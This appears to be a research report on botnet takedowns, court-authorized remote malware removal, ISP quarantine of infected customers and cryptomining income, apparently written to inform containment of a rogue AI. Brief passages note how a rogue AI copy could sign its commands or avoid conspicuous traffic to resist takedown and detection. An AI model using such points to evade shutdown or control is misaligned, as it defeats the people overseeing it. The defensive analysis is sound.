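Glassworm's operators chose channels that nobody could easily shut down. Their malware, which had targeted software developers since at least early 2025, spread through add-ons for code editors and through packages that developers install in their own projects. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*, it could learn where to find its operators in four ways:

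- from notes attached to transactions on the Solana blockchain, a public record that nobody can edit afterwards
- from BitTorrent's peer-to-peer network, which ordinary people use to share files
- from the titles of events in Google Calendar
- from ordinary rented servers, which also delivered the malware itself

CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation disrupted all four at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. If they had left one working, the operators could have used it to direct the bots to new servers. The infected machines now contact an address that CrowdStrike runs. The company did not explain how it dealt with the blockchain messages, which remain public, or say how many machines were involved.

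The number of infected computers may matter less here than for most botnets. Developers' computers often hold passwords and keys for cloud services, so a few of these computers could give an intruder access to far more computing power than thousands of cameras would.

### Emotet and RapperBot

Emotet was a botnet of Windows PCs whose operators let other criminals install malware on them. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over its servers. The US Justice Department put the number of infected computers at 1.6 million over the previous nine and a half months, so fewer would have been online at once.

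Because the police controlled the servers, they could also send the bots a file. German federal police supplied one that redirected the machines to police servers and removed Emotet on 25 April 2021. Rossow and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that police might clean up a botnet this way if they captured its command system. US authorities have since used court warrants to delete other malware from victims' computers.

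Emotet returned on 14 November 2021, almost ten months after the seizure, when the operators of TrickBot, another botnet, began installing a new version on PCs they already controlled. Emotet had once helped TrickBot spread in the same way. Lumen, a network company, counted about 130,000 Emotet bots between November and the following March, less than a tenth of the earlier total, though over a shorter period. The uninstaller had removed a program from each PC, but the people who knew how to build and run Emotet could still get access to other infected machines.

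US officials claimed to have taken control of RapperBot, a botnet of cameras, video recorders and routers. It used code from Mirai and had been active since 2021, according to NSFOCUS's *US Officials Claim to Have Gained Control of the RapperBot*. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man from Oregon with running it. SQ Magazine reported that it had used between 65,000 and 95,000 devices at a time.

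Criminals soon began using up to 95,000 of the freed devices in new attacks. Jacobs reports in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* that Aisuru's operators took more than a quarter of them, roughly 24,000. Damian Menscher, an engineer at Google, said the competing groups had tried to seize the devices "as fast as possible". An infected device is often harder for rivals to take while its operator defends it, so a takedown that leaves the device unsecured can help whichever group scans the internet fastest.

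Aisuru had at least 700,000 devices by October. RapperBot's former devices would have made up only about 3% of these, so Aisuru did not depend heavily on gaining them.

### Aisuru after the March 2026 seizure

In the three weeks before American, Canadian and German authorities seized the Aisuru botnet's servers, its operators issued an average of 1,559 attack commands a day. On 19 March 2026 the number of commands fell from 686 to zero overnight. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* is based on recordings of these commands by a security company that had been following the botnet since February.

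Bitsight did not detect commands again until 15 April, 27 days after the seizure, although it describes the blackout as lasting three weeks. From then on the operators issued an average of 521 commands a day, a third of the earlier rate, with repeated interruptions of several days.

The botnet may have been silent for less time than these records suggest. Bitsight had lost its own connection to Aisuru and regained it only after finding a new malware sample that looked up its servers through a different domain. The operators were active in the meantime, since 123 new server addresses appeared in the week of 24 March alone. Bitsight thinks they were struggling to set up replacements. They had been adding about 31 new server addresses a week, but after April they generally used about one a week.

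The drop in commands doesn't mean that Aisuru lost two thirds of its devices, because a command can go to any number of bots and the operators may have lost customers as well as machines. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs, a security company, pointed out in SC Media's *US, Canada and Germany take down four large DDoS botnets* that the authorities had removed only the communication servers, and he predicted that many of the devices would end up in new botnets.

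Police in Canada and Germany had also acted against suspected operators on the day of the seizure, but somebody still restarted the business and later made it harder to seize. At the end of June 2026, Aisuru's operators began using their bots to install separate proxy software on Android devices. This software looks for its command servers in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, and tries ordinary domains only if that fails. A registrar had suspended Aisuru's main domain after the March seizure, a step that registrars can't take against a blockchain record.

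On 7 July Bitsight saw Kimwolf spreading the same software through the same relay server. Both botnets were therefore still operating almost four months after the takedown, although Bitsight was no longer seeing attack commands for Aisuru when it published.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives the best available figures for each case, but they measure different things. Only the figures for RapperBot and the second Kelihos botnet include an estimate of how many machines the operators controlled at once.

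| Botnet and date of takedown | Method | Machines | Time to return | Size on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | False peer lists, domains | About 40,000 addresses | Days, as a new botnet | About 8,000 machines early on, then 110,000 addresses by March 2012 |
| Kelihos, March 2012 | False peer lists | 118,000 identifiers in about a week, 14,000 online at once | About a week, as a new botnet | Unknown at first; 50,000 to 75,000 machines in the version from 2013 |
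| GameOver Zeus, May 2014 | Domains, false peer lists, servers | More than 2 million over an unstated period | About six weeks, as a new version | Far smaller |
| Kelihos, April 2017 | Arrest, false peer lists | 50,541 | No return known | None |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Servers, then an uninstaller | 1.6 million over nine and a half months | Almost ten months | About 130,000 over four months |
| RapperBot, August 2025 | Charges against the operator, control of the botnet | 65,000 to 95,000 at once | No return known, but rivals took devices at once | More than a quarter of the devices went to Aisuru |
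| Aisuru, March 2026 | Servers, domains | At least 700,000 in October 2025 | 27 days at most | A third as many attack commands |
| Glassworm, May 2026 | All four command channels together | Not published | No return known | None |
| Sality, August 2026 | False peer lists, domains | About 15,000 | No return known | None |

Glassworm has been down for only about six months and Sality for only about three, and Emotet took longer than that to reappear. The cases are also not a random sample, since police and security companies mostly target large or notorious botnets, whose operators tend to have more money and experience than most.

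### Studies of many takedowns

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by measuring total criminal activity before and after many takedowns. In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues used a large set of spam records to build a statistical model for each internet provider, which separated each takedown's effect on the amount of spam from other factors. According to the summary of the results in *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021), most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. Those that included a seizure worked best over the long term. A takedown in one region sometimes reduced spam elsewhere and sometimes increased it.

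Flooding attacks sold as a service recovered after a similar delay. Police seized many of the sellers' websites in December 2022, and *Assessing the Aftermath* found that over half came back, after a median of one day. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that the number of attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% but had recovered after about six weeks. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect. These results are less relevant to botnets than the spam data, because the police seized the websites where customers placed orders and some of the services did not use bots.

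Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations more closely. Their data covered downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. One operation was Dridex, which stole banking passwords. The authorities had arrested one of its operators in August 2015 and spent about two months that autumn redirecting its domains to a sinkhole. Yet the number of servers delivering Dridex grew throughout that period and kept growing until the end of February 2016.

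The sinkhole may have covered only the servers that sent commands, while other servers delivered the malware to new victims. The operators, who knew that the police were after them, may also have expanded to replace the machines they expected to lose. In either case, defenders could not judge a takedown only by how many bots contact their sinkhole.

The pattern was different for Upatre, a program that installed other malware. Its activity fell for several weeks after police in Moscow moved against the group behind Dyre, the banking malware that Upatre mainly delivered. Upatre had mostly reached victims through email services, but from April 2016 it relied heavily on a file-sharing site and on Russian domains probably created by a domain generation algorithm. Ife and colleagues think the change may have been a response to the takedown five months earlier, though their data cannot rule out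 other reasons.

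## Court-authorized removal of malware from victims' computers

Police can seize a criminal's command server, but the infected computers belong to people who have done nothing wrong. To remove the malware, police have to access those computers without asking the owners and change what is on them. US authorities did this very cautiously in 2011. By early 2025 it had become common practice for the FBI, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

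The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search or seizure, but the property's owner does not have to be a suspect. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, from a 2023 case about hijacked routers, cites a 1978 Supreme Court ruling that let police search an innocent party's premises for evidence. It argues that the government may seize a hijacked router as a tool of crime, and that deleting the malware remotely is less intrusive than taking the router.

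### Coreflood and the owners' consent

Coreflood stole banking passwords from Windows PCs. It had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade, and hundreds of thousands were still infected in April 2011, according to the Department of Justice. The department sued 13 unknown operators for fraud and illegal interception, and a court in Connecticut issued a temporary restraining order. The authorities seized five command servers and 29 domains, and the FBI put two substitute servers in their place.

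Whenever an infected PC in the United States contacted a substitute server, the server sent Coreflood a command to stop running. When the PC restarted, Coreflood started again, contacted the server and received the same command. An agent stated in a court filing that the FBI had also tested Coreflood's command to uninstall itself (Neumiller (2011), in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller*). But the government was wary of using it. "They didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit," Barry Greene, whose non-profit hosted the substitute servers, told Krebs on Security.

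The FBI gave internet providers lists of infected addresses and asked them to tell the affected customers. Its local offices contacted the victims it could identify, including hospitals, banks, colleges and hundreds of businesses, and offered them a form to sign if they consented to removal. By June, 24 of these victims had signed, and the FBI had sent their computers about 19,000 uninstall commands. None reported any harm, according to Krebs on Security (2011).

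Most of the decline in Coreflood infections had causes other than the stop command. The Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that daily contacts from infected computers fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad between 13 and 22 April. Foreign computers received no stop command, and the FBI's warnings had probably reached few of their owners. The most likely explanation is that antivirus companies caught up with Coreflood because it could no longer update itself. The last day of the count was also Good Friday, when many office computers were probably off.

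By June the botnet had shrunk by 95%, according to eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs*, and the FBI wanted to switch off its remaining server. Coreflood would then start running again on the PCs that were still infected, but its operators could not reach them without the seized domains.

### One warrant for many districts

Authorities could act on a botnet through a restraining order against fraud, but a search warrant was harder to obtain because Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally limited magistrate judges to property in their own districts. A large botnet can have machines in all 94 federal districts. The Justice Department said that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants would be impossible in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024).

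Rule 41(b)(6)(B), an amendment that took effect in 2016, lets one judge authorize remote searches inside and outside the judge's district. The crime under investigation must be damaging computers without authorization, and the damaged computers must be in at least five districts. Agents generally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. They must make "reasonable efforts" to give the owners a copy, but a judge can let them wait, usually for up to 30 days.

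A second part of the amendment covers suspects who hide their location. It followed a 2013 case, described in *A Warrant to Hack* (Lerner, 2016), in which a judge refused the FBI a warrant to hack a computer whose location was unknown. Much of the debate about the amendment conflated the two parts, although botnet removals rely only on the first.

### Qakbot

Qakbot was a botnet of Windows PCs whose operators sold ransomware gangs access to the infected PCs. In August 2023 the FBI and police in six European countries took over the botnet, under a US warrant that covered infected computers in the United States. The Department of Justice (2023) published the affidavit, which describes how they did it.

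Some of Qakbot's bots worked as relays, passing encrypted messages between the other bots and the operators' servers. The FBI had gained access to the operators' computers and obtained the encryption keys. It used the keys to make each relay install a replacement module with a new key, which locked the operators out. It then had the relays forward all traffic to an FBI server. Each bot checked for commands every one to four minutes, so the FBI could reach a running PC within minutes. The server sent each bot a command to download a program that removed Qakbot.

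Most accounts say Qakbot infected 700,000 computers. That figure is a cumulative count from September 2022 to mid-June 2023, not the number of computers the FBI cleaned. About 200,000 of them were in the United States and appeared to be still infected. On the day of the announcement, Krebs on Security (2023) wrote that the authorities had removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of machines. The removal was still under way at that point.

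It was less clear how owners would learn of this. The FBI had asked to delay notice by up to 30 days. The Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists Microsoft and the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned among several organizations that were helping to notify victims, but Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* reports that an unnamed FBI source had told a reporter victims would not be notified.

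Authorities announced no arrests in the operation. In December 2023, Microsoft reported a small phishing campaign that delivered a new version of Qakbot. As with Emotet, uninstalling the malware did not stop people from sending it out again.

### The KV botnet

The KV botnet consisted mostly of old Cisco and NetGear routers that no longer received security updates. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, used them to hide the source of its attacks on American infrastructure. A judge in Texas signed the first warrant on 6 December 2023, and the FBI removed the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States.

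The FBI identified infected routers, and the machines they communicated with, by sending a command that only infected routers would answer. It then used the malware's own protocol to command it to delete itself. As with Mirai, a restart would also have removed the malware but left the router open to reinfection. The FBI therefore also changed some settings, for instance to block communication with the machines that controlled the botnet.

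These changes were temporary too. The Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* explains that restarting the router would undo them, and that the router would then be vulnerable again unless the owner took other precautions. The FBI contacted owners directly where it could find an address and otherwise asked their internet providers to contact them.

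The operators reacted within days. From 8 to 11 December they contacted 3,045 devices around the world, including about a third of all NetGear ProSAFE firewalls online, according to *KV-botnet* by Black Lotus Labs, part of the network company Lumen. The lab found that 630 of these devices had contact with the malware delivery server on more than one day that month, and reported this as a 21% reinfection rate. That rate is only a rough indication, because contact with the server does not prove that an infection succeeded.

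Lumen blocked traffic to the operators' main servers and then to their backups, and by the end of January 2024 it considered this part of the botnet inactive. JDY, a related group of routers that searched the internet for targets, shrank from about 1,500 bots to 650. Lumen suspected that the FBI had not targeted JDY directly. By June 2026, JDY had recovered to more than 1,500 devices, according to *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs.

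Volt Typhoon also kept breaking into the same kinds of router. In November 2024, Computer Weekly reported a claim by the security company SecurityScorecard that the group had compromised 30% of the visible Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers in one month.

### PlugX

PlugX is spying software, and the version in this case belonged to Mustang Panda, another group that the US government says worked for China. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia discovered a server that controlled the infected PCs, and by July 2024 French police had taken over the infrastructure, according to Courthouse News. This version had a command that made it delete its files, stop running and remove itself.

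French police and Sekoia led the clean-up of PlugX. They shared the method with other countries through Europol, and it also removed PlugX from devices in Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria, according to *FBI deletes PlugX malware from over 4,200 computers*. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants in a row from a court in Pennsylvania. By the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI told the owners afterwards through their internet providers.

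*DOJ confirms FBI operation that mass-deleted Chinese malware* (2025) reports that French prosecutors put the number of infected computers at several million worldwide, including 3,000 in France. The American removals were well under 1% of the worldwide total. This version of PlugX also spread on USB sticks, so an infected stick could reinfect a PC that the FBI had cleaned.

### Operation Masquerade in 2026

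On 7 April 2026 the US government announced that the FBI had changed the settings of home and office routers in more than 23 states. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had stolen passwords for thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide. It had then changed where the routers looked up website addresses, so that it could send chosen victims to fake login pages.

The FBI's commands to the routers collected evidence, restored the normal lookup service and closed the route the GRU had used to get in, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. Owners could reverse the changes by resetting the router, and internet providers were to inform them. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reported that the operation involved thousands of routers and that their owners had not known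 in advance.

### Objections to remote removal

JD Supra reported that critics of the Rule 41 amendment feared surveillance without geographic limits, which could affect anyone who uses ordinary privacy tools. The Department of Justice's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”* replied that agents still had to show probable cause and that the rule only determined which court would hear them. That reading of the rule is correct, but a single judge now decides for thousands of owners who do not know about the case and cannot object.

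The Qakbot warrant is open to criticism because its list of things to seize mentions only data such as encryption keys, server lists and addresses, while the permission to install an uninstaller comes from the affidavit. The KV botnet warrant was more explicit and listed deleting the malware as a form of seizure. Techdirt criticized the Qakbot warrant for running to five pages and saying little about probable cause, but this is a weaker criticism because the 12-page affidavit sets out the evidence.

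The government says it cannot ask owners for permission first because the malware's operators would find out and respond. Volt Typhoon's reaction supports this, as does a later attempt by hackers working for a Chinese company to stop the FBI from disrupting their botnet of more than 200,000 devices. Asking everyone would also be slow. After two months, only 24 Coreflood victims had given written consent. These arguments justify acting before telling the owners, but not failing to tell them later.

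Removing malware remotely can also damage the machines. The FBI said it had tested its commands on every Cisco and NetGear model it had found in the KV botnet, and none of the operations described here is known to have broken anything. But nearly all of this evidence comes from the government, and an owner whose router failed would have had little reason to suspect the FBI. Tests are also less conclusive for Windows PCs, which vary far more than a few models of router.

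A US warrant gives the FBI no authority over computers in other countries. In the Coreflood case, the FBI sent its stop command only to American addresses and passed the foreign ones to police abroad. In the Qakbot operation, its servers sent the uninstaller to infected computers "in the United States and elsewhere". Six European governments took part, but the botnet was worldwide and probably included computers in countries that had not agreed. With PlugX, each country could decide whether to clean its own machines, which avoided acting without a country's agreement but took months.

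Removing malware does not necessarily fix the weakness that let it in. In 2022 the FBI removed Cyclops Blink, a Russian botnet's malware, from the devices that relayed its commands, but the owners still had to secure their devices themselves. The FBI also left any other malware on the Qakbot and KV machines. FBI officials acknowledged these limits and urged owners to replace old routers. Operation Masquerade did more by closing the GRU's way in, but it involved the FBI more deeply in managing other people's equipment.

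### Why defenders need the malware's own commands

The malware in the botnet cases already accepted orders from outside, so the FBI did not have to break into each PC or router. The FBI needed a way to reach the bots, an order they would accept, and a command that could be used to remove the malware. PlugX and the KV malware could delete themselves on command. Qakbot could download and run a file, so the FBI used it to deliver its own uninstaller, as police had done with Emotet.

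How easily defenders can imitate an operator depends on how the malware checks its orders. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that Coreflood was old and did not check who had sent its orders. Control of its domains was therefore enough. For Qakbot, the FBI also needed the operators' encryption keys. An operator can make imitation much harder by signing each order with a private key kept away from the command servers. The bots hold only the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. CrowdStrike could not send Sality's bots an uninstaller because Sality used signatures of this kind.

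A rogue AI could sign its orders in the same way, and a copy that ran independently might accept no outside orders. Defenders would then have to get in through the machine's own software. They could use a security flaw or a stolen password, but this is riskier and harder to justify to a judge. They could instead ask the software's maker to distribute a removal tool, like the one Microsoft distributed against Storm.

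## How internet providers notify and quarantine infected customers

An internet provider can cut off an infected machine without logging in to it or sending it a command, because the provider controls the customer's line. This works even if the malware accepts only signed commands, or none at all. The provider can also look up who the customer is. But it first has to learn that the machine is infected and decide that acting is worth the cost.

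### From an internet address to a customer

Providers mostly learn about infections from outsiders, who detect an infected machine when it contacts a sinkhole, attacks a honeypot (a decoy that imitates a vulnerable device) or sends messages to a network telescope (a block of unused addresses that nobody has a good reason to contact). Clearing houses such as the Shadowserver Foundation collect these detections and send each provider a daily list of the detected addresses in its network. The provider checks which customer had each address at the time of the detection. If several customers shared the address, the provider also needs the port number to identify the right one.

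Providers sometimes can't identify which customer to warn. Finland's Autoreporter service, which has collected malware sightings from all Finnish networks since 2006, recorded unusually many in 2013 and early 2014. According to Traficom, the agency that runs it, one operator had trouble linking addresses to connections and so could not warn its customers. Sightings fell quickly once the operator repaired its system.

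A provider that has identified an infected customer can email, write to or telephone them. It can also put the connection in a "walled garden", a restricted network in which the customer can reach only a few websites and sees a warning page when trying to open any other. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports the most careful test of these methods, carried out with a Dutch provider that had several million customers.

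That provider acted only on Shadowserver's reports, which covered a small part of the problem. Each day, a network telescope detected about 150 addresses infected with Mirai in the provider's consumer network, while Shadowserver detected only about a tenth as many. Both relied on the malware doing something conspicuous, such as scanning the internet or contacting a sinkhole. A hijacked machine that ran an AI model and did neither would not show up in such reports.

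### Fifty providers with half the infected addresses

Most infected customers use a relatively small number of the thousands of internet providers. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever used for real mail. Between 2005 and 2008, machines at 138 million different IP addresses contacted it. Botnets sent 80% to 90% of all spam at the time, so most of these IP addresses probably belonged to infected machines.

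The researchers matched the addresses to 200 large providers in 40 countries. In 2008, the ten providers with the most spam sources had about 30% of the worldwide total, and the top 50 had over half. The next 150 added only eight percentage points. Counting addresses over four years gives too large a share to providers that often change their customers' addresses, but daily averages showed a similar pattern.

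Providers of similar size often differed a hundredfold in their number of infected addresses, and more than tenfold even within one country. Large providers had slightly fewer infected addresses per customer than small ones, and average revenue per customer made no visible difference. This suggests that providers have considerable freedom to reduce infections, though some of the gap could come from differences in their customers or from some providers blocking the port that spam bots use.

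Few infected customers heard from their provider. Van Eeten and colleagues describe a provider with over four million customers that contacted about 1,000 a month. If only 1% of its customers had an infected machine, the provider reached about one in 40 of those 40,000 customers each month.

About 88% of the Mirai-infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues could classify belonged to consumer broadband providers, and only 0.2% belonged to hosting companies. Servers with data-centre AI chips are usually on hosting or cloud networks, so quarantines by home internet providers would rarely affect the machines best suited to running a large model.

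### A trial with 220 Mirai infections

The trial had two stages. From June to October 2017, the provider quarantined 97 customers infected with Mirai and showed them its usual notice. From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned another 123 to quarantine with a clearer notice, an email with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days.

The walled garden allowed access to 41 domains, including webmail, online banking, antivirus tools and a forum for elderly people. Customers could release themselves by describing in a form what they had done, though they lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days. They could also ask staff for help. Anyone who did neither got their connection back after 30 days.

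The researchers tracked customers through the provider's records, so changes of IP address did not affect the results. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if none of their sensors detected the infection again during the following 21 days. For comparison, they followed infected customers of the provider's budget brand and its business service, who received no notices.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
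|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, usual notice (first stage) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Budget brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business service, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine worked significantly better than no notice, by 18 points (p = 0.036), and email had no measurable effect. Because the groups were small, quarantine's true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. The clearer notice did slightly better than the usual one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

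About a third of quarantined customers told the provider that they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera. But about 40% of quarantined customers said they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an email. In interviews, half of the email group did not remember receiving the message.

### Why most infections ended without a warning

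Almost three quarters of the customers who received no notice were clean within two weeks, probably in part because switching a device off removes Mirai. About 37% of the infections in this group appeared only once or twice and disappeared from the telescope's records within an hour. Businesses tend to leave their equipment on, which probably explains why their infections lasted longer.

Only five of the 97 customers from the first stage reappeared in the infection data over five months. A restart doesn't explain why so few did. The researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Six of them caught Mirai again within an hour, one in less than two minutes. The seventh, a camera, blocked all logins for 30 minutes after each wrong password, which happened to protect it.

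Some of those customers had unplugged devices, changed passwords or reset their routers. Most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks, which Çetin and colleagues call a mystery. Other malware may have taken over some devices and stopped Mirai from returning. The researchers thought this unlikely, partly because none of these customers reappeared in the Shadowserver or honeypot data, but those sources detected only about a tenth as many infected addresses as the telescope did.

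The 74% figure may not hold for today's malware. NICT, a Japanese government research institute, found that in 2025 more devices worldwide were infected by bots without Mirai's characteristics than by Mirai. In Japan, Mirai's share of the infected sources probing for remote logins had fallen to around 30% by March 2026, according to JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026). Some newer malware also survives a restart. Finnish authorities advise owners to disconnect a device and take it to an electronic waste collection point if it comes with a backdoor that they can't remove and the maker won't fix (Traficom's *Malware can be hidden in a device* (2025)).

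### DNSChanger and the substitute servers

DNSChanger made infected computers look up website names on servers run by criminals, who could then send people to the wrong sites. From 2007, it infected about four million computers in more than 100 countries, according to CircleID's *Mega International DNS Malware Operation Dismantled, Reports FBI*. When police arrested the gang in November 2011, they could not switch off its servers without leaving the victims' browsers unable to find any website by name.

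A US court therefore let the Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit, run legitimate servers at the same addresses for 120 days. Paul Vixie, its founder, installed them overnight in New York and later described the work on CircleID. The servers kept victims online and recorded which customer addresses still depended on them, so that clearing houses could report those addresses to the internet providers.

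Cleanup was difficult. At first the only sure way to remove the malware was to reinstall Windows. DNSChanger had also altered the settings of many home routers, so a household could still depend on the substitute servers after all its computers were clean. Because those servers worked, victims saw no obvious problem to fix. In March 2012 hundreds of thousands still relied on them, and the court extended the deadline to 9 July.

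The number of addresses contacting the servers fell from 551,436 on 8 November 2011 to 210,851 on 8 July 2012, according to SlashGear's *DNSChanger* (2012). The number halved about every six months, three times as fast as Conficker infections did in a typical country. But 38% of the original number remained after eight months of publicity and free removal tools. Even among the Fortune 500, 12% of companies still had the malware in late June, according to Krebs on Security's *DNSChanger Trojan Still in 12% of Fortune 500* (2012).

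In a discussion preserved in Byrnes (2012), *DNS Changer items*, Andrew Fried, who worked on the DNS Changer clean-up, wrote that some providers had quarantined customers or warned them aggressively, some had redirected them to the provider's own lookup servers, and some had done nothing. Google (2012) thought many warning campaigns had failed because they could not single out the victims or were in the wrong language, and began warning affected users directly.

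According to M3AAWG (2013), an industry group, researchers at Georgia Tech compared the providers' results and found that phone calls, notices with the bill and redirection to a special web page were among the most effective methods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Dutch trial because the providers chose their own methods and may have differed in other ways.

The substitute servers stopped answering just after midnight on 9 July. The mass outages that some news reports had predicted did not happen, partly because many large providers had set up substitutes of their own. Verizon, which had up to 10,000 affected customers, sent them to a page that offered instructions and 30 days of free technical support (Route Fifty's *DNSChanger servers shut down, Internet survives* (2012)). Vixie accepted the providers' substitute servers as a way to get customers to call for help, but opposed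 running them permanently because the computers would stay infected.

### National schemes

Finland's scheme consists mainly of the Autoreporter service. During the Mirai outbreak of late 2016, the authorities also coordinated the filtering of network traffic. Traficom says this helped considerably to contain the outbreak.

In Germany, the government paid for a national call centre. In the Netherlands, providers with over 90% of the market signed an agreement to fight bots in their own networks, and said they already contacted infected customers and sometimes quarantined them. Australia's largest providers, under government pressure, were preparing a voluntary code that included contacting customers and filtering their connections. Van Eeten and colleagues, who described these three schemes in 2010, found no data on how many customers the Dutch providers actually contacted. None of the national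 schemes had a visible effect on the Conficker worm.

Japan tries to find vulnerable devices before criminals infect them. Since 2019, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) has tried to log in to devices on Japanese networks using weak passwords. When a login works, NICT gives the device's address to the internet provider, which warns the owner. The project, called NOTICE, now also looks for outdated software and existing infections. Ninety-six providers were participating in December 2025 (Takashima 2026, *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*).

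NICT also tested how people react to the warning emails. Only 5% of participants recognized that the warning concerned them. About half overlooked it, and roughly 40% noticed it but took it for spam or thought it had nothing to do with them. This fits the Dutch result that email made no difference.

The clearest improvements in Japan came when someone other than the device's owner acted. In one case, the number of devices spreading malware fell from about 6,000 to 2,000 after a router maker released a security update and NOTICE began sending warnings. After a provider for apartment buildings blocked outside access to a type of router built into the walls, NICT detected about 90% fewer vulnerable ones. Takashima reports that fewer than 10% of the devices NICT could log in to had gone on sale since Japan introduced security standards for new equipment.

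### Who pays and what the law requires

The provider usually pays for warnings and quarantine, while much of the benefit goes to the people its customers' machines would have attacked. About half of the quarantined customers in the Dutch trial called the help desk. At that rate, the provider with 40,000 infected customers could have expected around 20,000 calls if it had quarantined them all. Of the 97 customers in the first stage, 18 said they could not work because of the quarantine, 13 complained about the disruption and five threatened to cancel. Losing customers is expensive when most people already have a provider, and few people choose a provider for its security.

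Providers also faced little outside pressure. In *DNS Changer*, a talk to network operators, Kaeo (2012) explained providers' earlier inaction with the words "No one to force issue". Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments might have to make providers partly liable for infected customers.

The law still generally does not require providers to quarantine infected customers. The European Union's NIS2 directive, which member states had to apply from October 2024, requires telecom providers to tell customers threatened by a significant cyberattack what they can do about it, but does not require quarantine. Germany's Telecommunications Act more specifically requires a provider that learns of a disturbance coming from a customer's equipment to notify the customer, if it knows who that is, and to point to tools for fixing the problem where feasible.

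In July 2026, Japan's communications ministry and police announced an alliance against the abuse of residential proxies (MIC (2026)), and its members are to discuss how to respond. Proxies are hard for providers to detect because a TV box relaying a stranger's web traffic can look much like one its owner is using.

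## Cryptocurrency mining in browsers and on personal computers

Mining malware makes money by using a hijacked machine's processor, so its income is close to a market price for stolen computation. For an ordinary computer, that price has usually been a few cents a day, and sometimes less than one cent.

### How mining pays

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records payments in a public chain of blocks. To add a block, a miner combines the latest payments with a reference to the previous block and an arbitrary number, and computes a hash of the result. A hash is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. If the hash is low enough, the miner wins newly created coins. Otherwise the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again.

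No known shortcut exists, so a computer's chance of winning depends on how many hashes it computes per second. The network adjusts the difficulty to keep blocks coming at a steady rate, about one every ten minutes for Bitcoin and every two minutes for Monero. A miner's average daily income is:

income = (h / H) × C × P

Here h is the miner's hash rate, H is the hash rate of the whole network, C is the number of coins issued per day and P is the price of a coin. When other people add computers, H rises and each existing machine earns less.

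A single PC could take centuries to win a block, so most miners join a pool, which divides the search among its members and shares the winnings according to the work each has done. Botnet operators usually join pools too.

Specialised chips soon made ordinary PCs nearly useless for mining Bitcoin. Huang (2017), in *Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities and Uncover Potential Identities*, puts an average desktop PC at 2 to 10 million hashes a second and a dedicated machine at 13 trillion, more than a million times as many. Thieves turned to Monero, a currency launched in 2014 that hides who pays whom. Its hash function needed a lot of memory access as well as arithmetic, and its developers changed the function periodically, which discouraged companies from designing chips for it.

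### Early Bitcoin botnets

Huang and nine colleagues published the first large study of mining botnets, *Botcoin*, in 2014, and Huang reprinted it in the dissertation. They extracted payment addresses and pool accounts from malware, then followed the payments in Bitcoin's public records. They traced about 4,500 bitcoins, worth about $118,000 when the pools paid them out. This total excludes operations whose earnings they could only roughly estimate, such as one that may have mined 10,000 bitcoins when each was worth about a dollar.

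They also calculated what one machine could earn. On 30 November 2013, with Bitcoin at about $1,100, a low-end PC computing 4 million hashes a second would have earned 0.3 cents a day. A PC with a graphics card capable of 100 million would have earned 7.8 cents. For most of 2012 and early 2013, even the low-end PC could have earned more than a cent. Criminals could buy infected PCs in Asia for half a cent to a cent each, so a buyer earning 0.3 cents a day from each PC would have recovered the price within about three days.

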